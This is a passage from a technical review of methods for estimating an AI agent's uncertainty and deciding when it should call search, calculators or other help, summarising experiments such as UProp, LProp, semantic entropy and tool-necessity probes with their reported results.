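The simplest alternative to multiplying confidence scores is to add up the uncertainty at each step, giving important steps more weight. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) does this with weights based on the current state and the history. The weights rise when the agent's reasoning has drifted from the question or doesn't fit what its tools returned. Doubt about a departure date can then count for more than doubt about a seat. However, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *UProp* that SAUP learns its weights from tasks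 with known outcomes in the same domain, which a new product may not have.

UProp divides the uncertainty at each step into the part that would remain if all earlier decisions were fixed and an inherited part, which reflects how much the current decision depends on earlier ones that could have gone differently. To estimate both, the system samples ten possible decisions at a step, picks one at random, and repeats the process from there until the run ends. It makes ten such runs. The spread of the samples at a step gives that step's own uncertainty. For the inherited part, UProp compares the wording of each earlier decision with the alternatives sampled at the same step. The more the alternatives differ, the more uncertainty the step passes on. UProp then adjusts for the number of steps, since longer runs would otherwise always look more uncertain.

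Duan and colleagues tested whether the resulting score could tell successful runs from failed ones. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp's AUROC averaged 0.771 across five models, against 0.748 for the best competing method. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts, it averaged 0.628 against 0.593. Removing the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps lowered the operating-system scores by 4 to 7 percentage points, so that part was useful. However, the gains over simpler methods are small for the effort of running each task ten times. Repeated runs are practical for a quiz question, but not for an action such as cancelling a real booking, which an agent can't repeat to see how its decisions vary.

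### LProp: keeping the rejected alternatives

A single uncertainty score can tell the next step to be careful, but it doesn't contain the other possible answers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, a paper from November 2026, pass those on as well. At a hand-over, LProp sends a list of candidate answers. Each comes with its probability and a set of 64 numbers condensed from the model's internal activity, which record how the earlier evidence bore on that answer. As new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities:

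new weight ∝ [(1 − α) × inherited weight + α × weight from the new evidence] × e^ρ

Here α sets how far the new evidence replaces the inherited view, and ρ raises or lowers each candidate separately. LProp then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and picks the most probable answer. In one statistics question, the first step gave 92% to the wrong answer, D, and 5% to the right one, B. A separate derivation raised LProp's probability for B to 77%, and a check of that derivation raised it to 87%. Shi and colleagues chose this case afterwards as an illustration.

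The full test turned four sets of questions into hand-overs. In the BoolQ reading questions, for example, the first step received one third of a passage and the later step received only the other two thirds. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B were each tested on all four sets. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85, compared with 0.37 to 0.65 for SAUP and 0.45 to 0.65 for UProp. Its answers also scored 0.3 to 12 percentage points higher than those of the best rival method. On average, LProp processed 71% less text than UProp.

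The comparison gave LProp some advantages. Its network was trained on 512 to 4,096 questions for each set, while SAUP and UProp only estimate risk, so the researchers had to add a step in which the model reconsidered its answer. They also used a simpler version of SAUP's weights. Comparing different hand-overs within LProp, all using Qwen3-8B, shows more about what the later step needs.

| Question set | Questions | Right before new evidence | Right after: probabilities only | Right after: short text summary | Right after: full LProp |
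|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA | 480 | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| MMLU mathematics | 314 | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA | 512 | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

Over the four sets, passing on only probabilities gained 77 right answers, a summary of the earlier evidence of at most 128 tokens (about 100 words) gained 168, and full LProp gained 203. Most of the benefit was therefore available in ordinary text. This matters because LProp needs access to a model's internal activity, which the makers of closed models don't normally provide. None of these versions passed on an answer alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm comes from leaving out the uncertainty altogether. It also released evidence on a fixed schedule, so the later step never had to decide whether the uncertainty passed to it justified a search.

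### Errors that spread between agents

Agents also hand over work to each other when they divide up a task or debate an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that treat another agent's uncertain output as fact instead of asking for clarification, which spreads one error through the group. Lin and colleagues explain why the resulting agreement can mislead. Suppose nine agents are each right 70% of the time on a yes/no question, and all nine give the same answer. The odds that they are right are about 2,000 to 1 if they worked independently, but only 7 to 3 if eight of them copied the first.

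A system that escalates when its agents disagree would miss this kind of error, because copying removes the disagreement. A method by Huang and colleagues, included in Lin and colleagues' review, reconstructs which agents read which messages and tests whether each agent would have voted differently without them. It then gives less weight to the votes that would have changed.

The problem also affects rules for ending a debate. Another method in the review adds up the evidence after each round, accepts the answer once the evidence is strong enough, and escalates or abstains if the evidence points firmly the other way. With a tolerated error rate of 5% in each direction, the system stops when the odds reach 19 to 1. If the agents are independent and 70% accurate, a lead of four votes is enough to accept an answer. But four votes that repeat the same confident mistake would also end the debate,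 although the last three add no evidence.

### Mistakes that an agent can undo

In many real tasks, an agent can succeed without getting every step right. For example, it may open the wrong page and then go back. Suppose half of its errors are harmless and it later repairs half of the rest. Then 0.25% of steps do lasting damage, and the agent completes 78% of 100-step tasks without any flag. Adding the flag that catches 80% of errors, with perfect help, raises this to 95%. The gain is now 17 percentage points instead of 45, but the flag causes just as many needless pauses.

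Being able to undo an error does not always save the task. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, 201 of Qwen3.5-9B's 512 runs contained an error by the planner's measure. In about 60% of those runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before its first error. But only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded, which implies a success rate of about 78% for the others. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the agent using up some of its 50 steps to undo the damage. Harder games may explain part of the gap, because they probably produce both more errors and more failures.

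The first error came about a third of the way through a run, on average, and the agent's stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. A flag triggered by low stated confidence would often have missed the error, and one triggered only once the run was visibly failing would have left the agent too few steps to recover.

How much of this carries over to working agents is less clear. After reviewing failed runs that other researchers had annotated, Sinha and colleagues judged that errors building on earlier errors contributed to roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in a shopping task was right.

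The calling threshold from the last section is higher for steps where an error loses more. With the same help and the same penalty of 0.1 per call, the threshold is 29% for opening a page, if choosing the wrong one loses 0.25 points compared with a right step. It is 84% for cancelling a ticket, if choosing the wrong one loses 10 points. An agent that is 60% sure should therefore open the page without help, but get help before it cancels the ticket.

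## Experiments that switch search and tools on and off

Researchers can't tell from logs what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently, so they give a model the same questions twice, once without the tool and once with a required tool call. By comparing the two answers to each question, they can see whether the model needed help and whether the tool provided it. If they also run the model with the tool optional, they can check whether it calls the tool when doing so helps.

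Wu and colleagues used this design to test seven models with two tools on six tasks. The three web search tasks were describing 500 people, places and things mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations, answering 500 real user queries, and answering 314 short factual questions from the BFCL benchmark. The three calculator tasks were solving 1,319 school word problems rewritten with large numbers (GSM-Hard), multiplying two to seven numbers (1,000 problems), and squaring numbers up to 40 digits long (1,000 problems).

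### Describing people, places and things

GPT-4o scored each description by splitting it into claims and checking them on the web. The score was the share of claims that were right, and the test counted a model as needing search if it scored below 0.9 without it. A refusal scored zero, so the test gave no credit for abstaining.

| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Own choice (share searched) | Best in hindsight (share searched) |
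|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

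No model scored higher when it chose whether to search than when search was compulsory, and the shares in the table help explain why. Mistral never searched, though searching would have raised its score by 0.13. Llama always searched, and Gemma and Qwen3-30B-Instruct nearly always did, so giving them the choice was little or no different from compulsory search. GPT-OSS-120B was selective, but it searched half as often as the hindsight optimum. With three other search engines, it again scored lower when it chose (0.72 or 0.73) than when search was compulsory (0.75 to 0.78).

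Compulsory search could also do harm. For GPT-OSS-120B, it improved 44% of the descriptions that needed help but worsened 32% of the good ones. Its description of "Sky Blue" was one that got worse. Without search, the model described the colour and got every claim right. With search, it received pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and an American women's team. It then described the two clubs instead, and only 58% of its claims were right.

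Some of the 32% may be scoring noise. A description that already scores close to 1 has little room to improve, so random changes in the checker's verdicts will tend to lower its score. A second run without search would have shown how much scores fall by chance.

### The other five tasks

The models' own choices did slightly better elsewhere. This table counts how often the seven models beat, tied with or lost to a policy of always calling, using scores to two decimal places. The last column counts the models that beat both always calling and never calling.

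| Task | Tool | Beat always calling | Tied | Lost | Beat both fixed policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Search | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| User queries | Search | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| BFCL questions | Search | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GSM-Hard | Calculator | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Products | Calculator | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Squares | Calculator | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Letting models choose when to call a tool beat always calling it in 8 of 42 comparisons. Five of those wins were on GSM-Hard, and they are weak evidence of good judgement because the calculator made all five models less accurate. The models beat compulsory use by calling the calculator less often, and would have done better still by never calling it. Letting models choose beat both always calling and never calling in only three comparisons, and two of those margins were 0.01. In the third, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.57 on user queries when it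 chose whether to search, 0.53 without search and 0.45 with compulsory search.

The value of a call also depended on the model. Because BFCL answers are either right or wrong, we can estimate from the published scores how many answers search fixed and how many it spoiled. For GPT-OSS-120B, search fixed about 66% of wrong answers and spoiled about 8% of right ones. For GPT-5.5, the figures were about 31% and 29%. With the same penalty per call as in the earlier example, GPT-OSS-120B should search whenever its confidence is below about 80%, and GPT-5.5 only when its confidence is below about 44%. The gap may partly come from the test's 512-token limit on replies. Wu and colleagues note that this limit may understate the value of tools for models that can reason at greater length.

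### What the hindsight optimum measures

No deployed system can reach the hindsight optimum, because it takes the better of the two answers after both have been scored. Luck also raises it. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly with or without search, and the two attempts are independent, search is useless, but taking the better answer gives 75% accuracy. GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between runs, so part of the gap between 0.86 and 0.94 is probably luck, which no trigger could exploit. The six open models ran at a setting that removes most of this variation. For them, the optimum was 0.05 to 0.13 above always searching on the description task, which is an upper limit on what a better trigger could add there.

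A fair test of how much self-knowledge helps would have to keep the model and the tool the same and change only the trigger. Comparing the seven models with each other doesn't show this, because they also differ in size, knowledge and how well they use search results.

### A better trigger for the same model

Wu and colleagues came close to such a test. For each open model, they trained a small network to predict need from the model's internal activity, then used its predictions to decide when to call a tool. They tested each network on questions left out of its training. On the description task, the AUROC for predicting need ranged from 0.55 for Mistral to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

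With no limit on calls, the network scored the same as compulsory search for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B while searching on 72% and 70% of the questions, respectively. For the other four models, it scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower than compulsory search. On this task, the better trigger reduced the number of searches but did not improve answers over searching every time.

A trigger is more useful when calls are limited. Wu and colleagues use the term "affordability" for whether the gain from a call justifies its cost. With a budget of 200 calls, for example, the best policy uses them on the 200 questions where search helps most. When the instructions gave the price of a call and the number of calls left, most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still made too many. When the models had to keep track of the remaining calls themselves, none stayed within the budget.

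With calls limited to 40% of the descriptions, the trained network beat the model's own choices for five of the six models, by 0.02 to 0.05, and tied for GPT-OSS-120B. The baseline was weak, though, because the researchers applied the limit to a model's own choices by keeping its calls in order until the limit was reached. A model that searches on every question therefore uses all its calls on the first 200, whatever they are.

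Predicting need can even lower a model's score if the model uses the tool badly. Mistral scored 0.52 on GSM-Hard without a calculator and 0.28 when it had to use one. When the network decided which questions needed the calculator, Mistral scored 0.43, compared with 0.51 when it decided for itself. The network chose questions that Mistral was likely to get wrong, but Mistral often got them wrong with the calculator too, and missed some that it would have got right without it. Wu and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether a call would help, but these were less reliable, even when given a description of the tool.

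Telling a model to make fewer tool calls cuts necessary calls along with unnecessary ones, according to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026). Under such instructions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost about 2.5 times as much accuracy per saved call on hard tasks as on easy ones. For Qwen3-14B, reasoning before each decision more than halved the loss per saved call on easy tasks, but the loss on hard tasks remained large.

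### Search built into commercial models

The open models in these experiments used a search tool that the researchers had connected. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) instead tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the search tools that OpenAI and Anthropic provide. Each model answered 783 questions about settled facts, once with search off and once with up to two searches available. Search raised accuracy from 52.3% to 84.6% for GPT-5-mini and from 41.4% to 74.7% for Haiku, and cost about one cent per question. These conditions favoured search, because Kale kept only questions whose answer appeared in the top one or two Google results.

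Haiku searched on 607 of the questions. Searching corrected 246 of its 363 wrong answers (68%) and made 26 of its 244 right answers wrong (11%), close to the 60% and 10% in the running example. The counts for GPT-5-mini give similar rates, but they don't fit its overall accuracy of 84.6%, which is 662 right answers out of 783. It got 505 questions right after searching and didn't search on 102, so it could have got at most 607 right.

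Kale also wrote 288 questions about current facts, such as who runs a company, and chose ones whose answers had changed since the models were trained. The models could not answer these from memory, so whenever they skipped a search, they skipped one they needed.

| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 288 | 288 |
| Right answers | 197 | 175 |
| Wrong without searching | 36 | 26 |
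| Wrong after searching | 55 | 87 |

A perfect trigger would have prevented at most 40% of GPT-5-mini's errors and 23% of Haiku's. The rest came after a search, and Kale blames them mainly on poorly worded queries. When the first search failed, a second one rarely helped.

Search also made the models' stated confidence less useful for deciding when to stop. On the settled facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 10 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and from 14 to 26 for Haiku. GPT-5-mini must have stated too little confidence in some of its right answers. Kale attributes the wider gaps to overconfidence, but overconfidence alone cannot produce a gap larger than the share of wrong answers, which was 15% for GPT-5-mini.

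In a simulation on the same questions, Kale tried a gate that decided whether to search based on the model's confidence when it answered without search. The gate did better than searching at random, and its accuracy peaked before it searched every time. This is more encouraging than the results on the description task, but Kale tried the thresholds on the same questions used to measure accuracy, which favours the gate. There was also no comparison run in which the model had to search.

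### Calls on questions the model can already answer

Search can supply facts that a model lacks, whereas a calculator or a program often does work that the model could do itself. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models the option of running Python code on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Each model answered every question eight times without the tool, then eight more times with it available. A question counted as simple for a model if at least half of its answers without the tool were right, and as complex otherwise.

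The six leading models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, averaged 0.53 tool calls per simple question and 0.58 per complex one, so they hardly adjusted their tool use to their own ability. With the tool available, their average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple questions and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on complex ones.

Both changes are probably exaggerated, because the researchers sorted questions by the same scores they then compared with the tool results. A question that a model got right by luck counts as simple, and its score will tend to fall next time even without a tool. The same effect raises scores on complex questions. GLM-4.6's accuracy on complex questions rose by 28 percentage points, but it made only 0.1 calls per question, so its calls can account for at most 10 of those points.

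Recombining the two groups avoids this problem. Of the 15 models with published group sizes, 13 were less accurate on the full set when they had the tool. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 95.3% to 91.5%. The two exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score of 36% without the tool is suspiciously low for school problems, and SimpleTIR-7B, whose developers had removed runs with useless tool steps from its training.

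Zeng and colleagues also measured unaided ability more precisely, with 1,024 attempts per question. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions it almost always got right without help. Having the tool lowered its accuracy on questions it got right more than about 80% of the time without the tool. Yet it often made no call on questions it got right less than 20% of the time.

They trace part of this behaviour to training that rewards right answers and ignores the number of calls. Under this training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per question. When each call reduced the reward by 0.05, the model's average number of calls across three sets of mathematics problems fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while its accuracy fell only from 51.9% to 50.8%. Another method trained ReTool-32B to prefer solutions with few calls, which cut calls by 83% and raised accuracy by 3 points.

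### The overhead of calling a tool

GPT-5.2 lost nearly four points of accuracy, though it made tool calls on at most about one question in ten. If the calls alone caused the drop, more than a third of them must have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Alternatively, the tool instructions themselves may make a model reason less well. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding the parts of a tool system one at a time. They used 500 GSM8K problems, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences. The table gives the percentage of right answers over all five versions.

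| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, no tool | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-style instructions, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Calls to a dummy tool that returns nothing useful | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Calls to a working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Calls to a tool that returns the final answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |

All three models scored 14 to 33 points lower with a working calculator than with no tool. On the original problems, which had no distracting sentences, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without a tool and 75.4% with one, so the distracting sentences were not the main reason for the drop. Even when the tool returned the final answer, the model did worse than it did without a tool.

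Zhang and colleagues treat the drop from tool-style instructions to the dummy tool as the overhead of calling a tool, and the recovery with a working calculator as the tool's benefit. This probably overstates both, because a useless result can mislead a model in ways that the calling procedure alone would not. The total loss is the same however they divide it. Most of the benefit was also redundant. Each model had solved, by ordinary reasoning, 90% to 95% of the problems that it got right with the calculator but wrong with the dummy tool.

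The loss was much smaller on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several passages. With tools for searching and reading the passages, the models scored 0.6 to 2.5 points lower than without tools. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that the benefit of tools varies with the task. The benefit was largest on the short factual questions of SimpleQA and weak in mathematics, where running code sometimes shortened the model's reasoning without improving the answer.

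Stronger models may lose less to this overhead. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, requiring GPT-5.5 to use a calculator raised its score from 0.72 to 0.75 on GSM-Hard and from 0.81 to 1.00 on squaring long numbers, where its unaided arithmetic was less reliable.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss in accuracy with a trained gate, which could make a model call the calculator again when it was about to answer. Together, the gate and an instruction to review each result raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a held-out half of the problems from 50.6% to 74.9%, which was still below the 82.6% it scored without a calculator.

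## Which signals show that a model needs help

A gate works only if its signal separates the questions a model would get wrong from those it would get right. The gates in the last section used the model's stated confidence or a small network trained on its internal activity. Researchers have also tried the probabilities the model assigns to its words, disagreement between repeated answers, markers the model learns to write, and features of the question.

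| Signal | How the system gets it | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | One short reply | Many scores are identical, and asking changes what the model does next |
| Token probabilities | Reads the probability of each word as the model writes | Almost none | Mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording |
| Disagreement among samples | Compares several answers to one question | Several more answers | Misses errors that the model repeats every time |
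| Hidden states | Applies a trained classifier to the model's internal activity | Labelled questions and access to the model | May work less well on new kinds of question |
| Trained markers | Trains the model to write a marker when it should retrieve | Retraining the model | Depends on who labelled the training examples |
| Question features | Classifies the question before the model answers | Almost none | May ignore what this particular model knows |

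### Stated confidence

A system can ask the model whether it needs help, which works with any model, including closed ones. The system can request a score from 0 to 100, or ask whether the model can manage without tools and read the probability of "no". However, models give the same few scores repeatedly. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* used Qwen3-4B-Instruct's scores to decide when to call tools, and cut-offs at the 10th, 30th and 50th percentiles gave identical results because so many tasks had the same score. An operator therefore could not make slightly fewer calls by moving the threshold.

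Asking a model whether it needs a tool can also change whether it calls one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four small models answer "yes" or "no" to whether a tool was necessary before they solved each problem. The answers matched the models' measured need poorly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question. Compared with when they were not asked, the models made a different decision about calling the tool on 18% to 49% of arithmetic problems and 21% to 35% of factual questions.

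### Token probabilities

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. FLARE, a method from 2023, retrieves documents whenever the probability of a token falls below a threshold, then rewrites the passage using them. Suppose an airline's AI agent writes, "The last flight departs at 18:40." It may give "departs" a probability of 50% because "leaves" would do just as well, and "18" 50% because other hours are also plausible. Only the uncertainty about the hour calls for a search, but FLARE treats them alike. DRAGIN, from 2024, ignores uncertainty about common words such as "the" and "at", which prevents some unnecessary searches but not the one triggered by "departs".

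Other methods compute each token's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many alternatives. They take the average or the maximum over the whole answer. A single doubtful date in a long answer can set the maximum while barely changing the average.

### Disagreement among samples

If a model gives different answers when asked the same question several times, it probably can't answer reliably. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning and ignores differences in wording. The system samples several answers to one question, and a smaller model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The system then adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is a group's total probability.

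In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94.

The first two mean the same thing, so semantic entropy uses 0.9 and 0.1:

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33.

If the second answer had been "Rome", there would be nothing to merge and both figures would be 0.94.

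*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of entropy that counts answers, for use when a system has no access to the model's probabilities. If seven of ten answers give one departure time, two give another and one gives a third, the entropy is 0.80. A low value means that the responses concentrate on a single meaning, according to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026). But ten identical wrong answers also have an entropy of zero, so a gate based on entropy would let the error through.

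Grouping answers is usually reliable for short replies. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 by hand and agreed with the smaller model on 92.7% for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the pairwise comparison with a method that turns each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose numbers are close. Generating the answers takes more work than grouping them. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers were often enough, but generating even ten may take more work than the search they are supposed to save. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) therefore trained a classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity, so it needs no repeated answers when used.

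### Hidden states, markers and the question itself

Hidden states are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes and generates text. SeaKR, from 2024, derives an uncertainty score from them, retrieves passages when the score is high, and keeps the passage that lowers the score most. A more direct approach is to train a probe, usually a weighted sum of the hidden states, to predict whether the model needs help. Researchers run the model without tools, record which questions it gets wrong, and fit the probe's weights to predict those errors. The probe can make this prediction before the model generates any text.

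Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues published in 2023, trained a model to generate special markers, one to trigger retrieval and others to rate whether a passage is relevant and supports the answer. The system can use the probability of the retrieval marker as a signal and compare it with a threshold. The training labels came originally from GPT-4, which judged whether documents would help with a request. Nobody tested whether the model being trained could already answer correctly without them, so the marker may not reflect gaps in that model's knowledge.

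AdaptiveRAG (2024) uses a separate small language model to classify each question as needing no retrieval, one retrieval or several. Mallen and colleagues' rule based on Wikipedia page views also depends only on the question. Such rules take little compute, but a classifier that suits one model may trigger needless searches when used with a more capable model.

The named systems from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, though they still appear as baselines. One large comparison shows which parts of them made them effective.

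### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve, including 8 published systems and 27 general measures of uncertainty. All used Llama 3.1 8B and the same Wikipedia search on six sets of 500 questions. The questions in three sets mostly need a single fact, and those in the other three need several facts combined. The table averages the published accuracy scores over each group of three sets, and the scores in the other columns over all six.

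| Method | Right, single-fact | Right, multi-step | Model calls per question | Retrievals per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 41.9% | 23.7% | 1.0 | 0 | – |
| Always retrieve once | 47.3% | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Maximum token entropy | 48.9% | 29.7% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| FLARE | 44.5% | 29.5% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.57 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 34.0% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 47.0% | 33.6% | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.60 |
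| Rowen (compares answers across languages and models) | 44.9% | 30.0% | 60.8 | 7.7 | 0.45 |
| IRCoT (retrieves after each reasoning step) | 45.1% | 34.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 | – |

On single-fact questions, the entropy gate was more accurate than any of the elaborate systems in the table and made far fewer calls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the simple measures as comparable to the published systems on multi-step questions, but entropy is about four to five points behind the best three in these averages.

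That gap seems to come from how the systems search, and probably not from better signals of when to search. IRCoT did best on multi-step questions without using any measure of doubt. It keeps retrieving until its reasoning reaches an answer. DRAGIN came second, but with an AUROC of 0.52 it was hardly better than chance at telling which questions the model could answer alone. Both systems can retrieve several times, whereas the entropy gate retrieves at most once.

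The same reasoning helps explain why simple measures were competitive with complex ones elsewhere. A single-fact question rarely needs a second search, so more complex methods add little and may bring in distracting passages. Accuracy also depends only loosely on the quality of the signal. Across the 27 uncertainty measures, the rankings by accuracy and by AUROC had a correlation of 0.65. Many of a gate's mistakes don't affect accuracy, because the model would have given the same answer with or without the documents.

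The entropy gate had a small advantage over always retrieving. It got 28 more questions right out of 3,000 and skipped about a fifth of the retrievals, but it needed nearly twice as many model calls because the model had to draft an answer before the system could measure its entropy. Most of the benefit came from TriviaQA, where accuracy was 65.0% with the gate, which retrieved for 22% of questions, and 61.0% when the system always retrieved. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the gate retrieved for every question.

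Two features of the comparison favour the simple measures. The researchers trained several classifiers on each uncertainty score and reported the one with the best final results. For methods that compare sampled answers, the published number of model calls equals one plus the number of retrievals, so it appears to leave out the extra samples. The entropy results don't have this second problem, because entropy needs only one answer.

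Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested each gate on a different set of questions from the one it was trained on. Accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the gates became noticeably worse at predicting whether the model could answer without retrieval, and they tended to retrieve more often. Accuracy may have held up because retrieving too often is similar to always retrieving, which was nearly as accurate. The same errors would matter much more with an expensive helper, such as a human specialist.

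### Calls that do not match needs

While these methods impose a decision on the model from outside, Cheng and colleagues examined the model's own decisions about using tools. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Each model first attempted each question ten times without tools, and they counted a tool as needed if any of the ten answers was wrong. They then offered the model a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for TruthfulQA, and recorded whether it used the tool.

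| Model and task | Needed but not called | Called but not needed | Total mismatch | Mismatch if it never called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
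| Qwen3-4B, factual | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, factual | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

Models called tools they didn't need, or failed to call tools they did need, on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Even a single model could make both errors. Qwen3-8B used the calculator on many sums it could do unaided, but often failed to search for facts it lacked.

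The last column, calculated from the same counts, shows that in seven of the eight cases a model that never called a tool would have had fewer mismatches than the real one. The real models' calls were therefore only weakly related to whether a tool was needed. Never calling a tool would not necessarily have produced better answers, though, because this measure counts a needless calculation the same as a missed one.

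The definition of need is also strict. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one error in ten attempts, so the question will often be counted as needing a tool. With the helper in the earlier worked example, such a model should answer alone. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 5 to 15, the share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7%, averaged over the four models. Some of the missed needs are therefore questions that the model usually gets right.

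### Recognition and action

A model may skip a necessary call because it doesn't detect the need, or because it detects the need but still doesn't make the call. To distinguish these cases, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict the need and another to predict the call. They treated the need probe's output at the end of the question as a measure of whether the model had detected the need. In most cases where the model's action didn't match the actual need, the need probe's prediction was correct. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

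A second experiment partly checks the claim that most mismatches arise after recognition. On questions left out of the probe's training, the researchers made the model follow the probe, forcing a tool call when the probe predicted need and blocking one when it didn't. Mismatches for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic fell from 41.6% of questions to 9.4%. So on at least 32.2% of questions, or 77% of the original mismatches, the probe was right and the model's own decision was wrong. The same calculation gives at least 61% for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, but lower bounds of only 35% and 45% for the two models on factual questions, where the claim depends on the researchers' question-by-question tracing.

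Even the clear results show only that a trained classifier can use the model's hidden states to predict whether the model needs help. The classifier learned from thousands of recorded successes and failures, which the model never saw. Hidden states also contain much information about the text of the question. A program that counted digits could predict many multiplication errors, but that would not be evidence that the model had recognized its limits. The need probe was weaker on factual questions, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the wording of such questions reveals little about their difficulty.

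They also make a geometrical argument. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and in the last layers, just before the model writes, the directions for need and for calling were almost at right angles. This also held for Llama-3.1-70B. But in the published counts for the arithmetic data, need and calling were only weakly correlated (between −0.07 and 0.22). Probes trained on two weakly related labels would be expected to point in different directions, so the angle may just be another measure of the same mismatch.

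When the researchers shifted the hidden states along the calling direction, they reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, so that direction influences calls. They did not run the equivalent test for need because, they argue, no output shows what a model has recognized, and they accept that the need result is only a correlation. A more informative test could shift the hidden states along the need direction and measure whether calls became more or less frequent. If they didn't change, the model was probably not using that information to decide. Until somebody runs such a test, the gap between recognition and action is a plausible explanation for the arithmetic errors but a less secure one for the factual errors.

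### Using a probe as the gate

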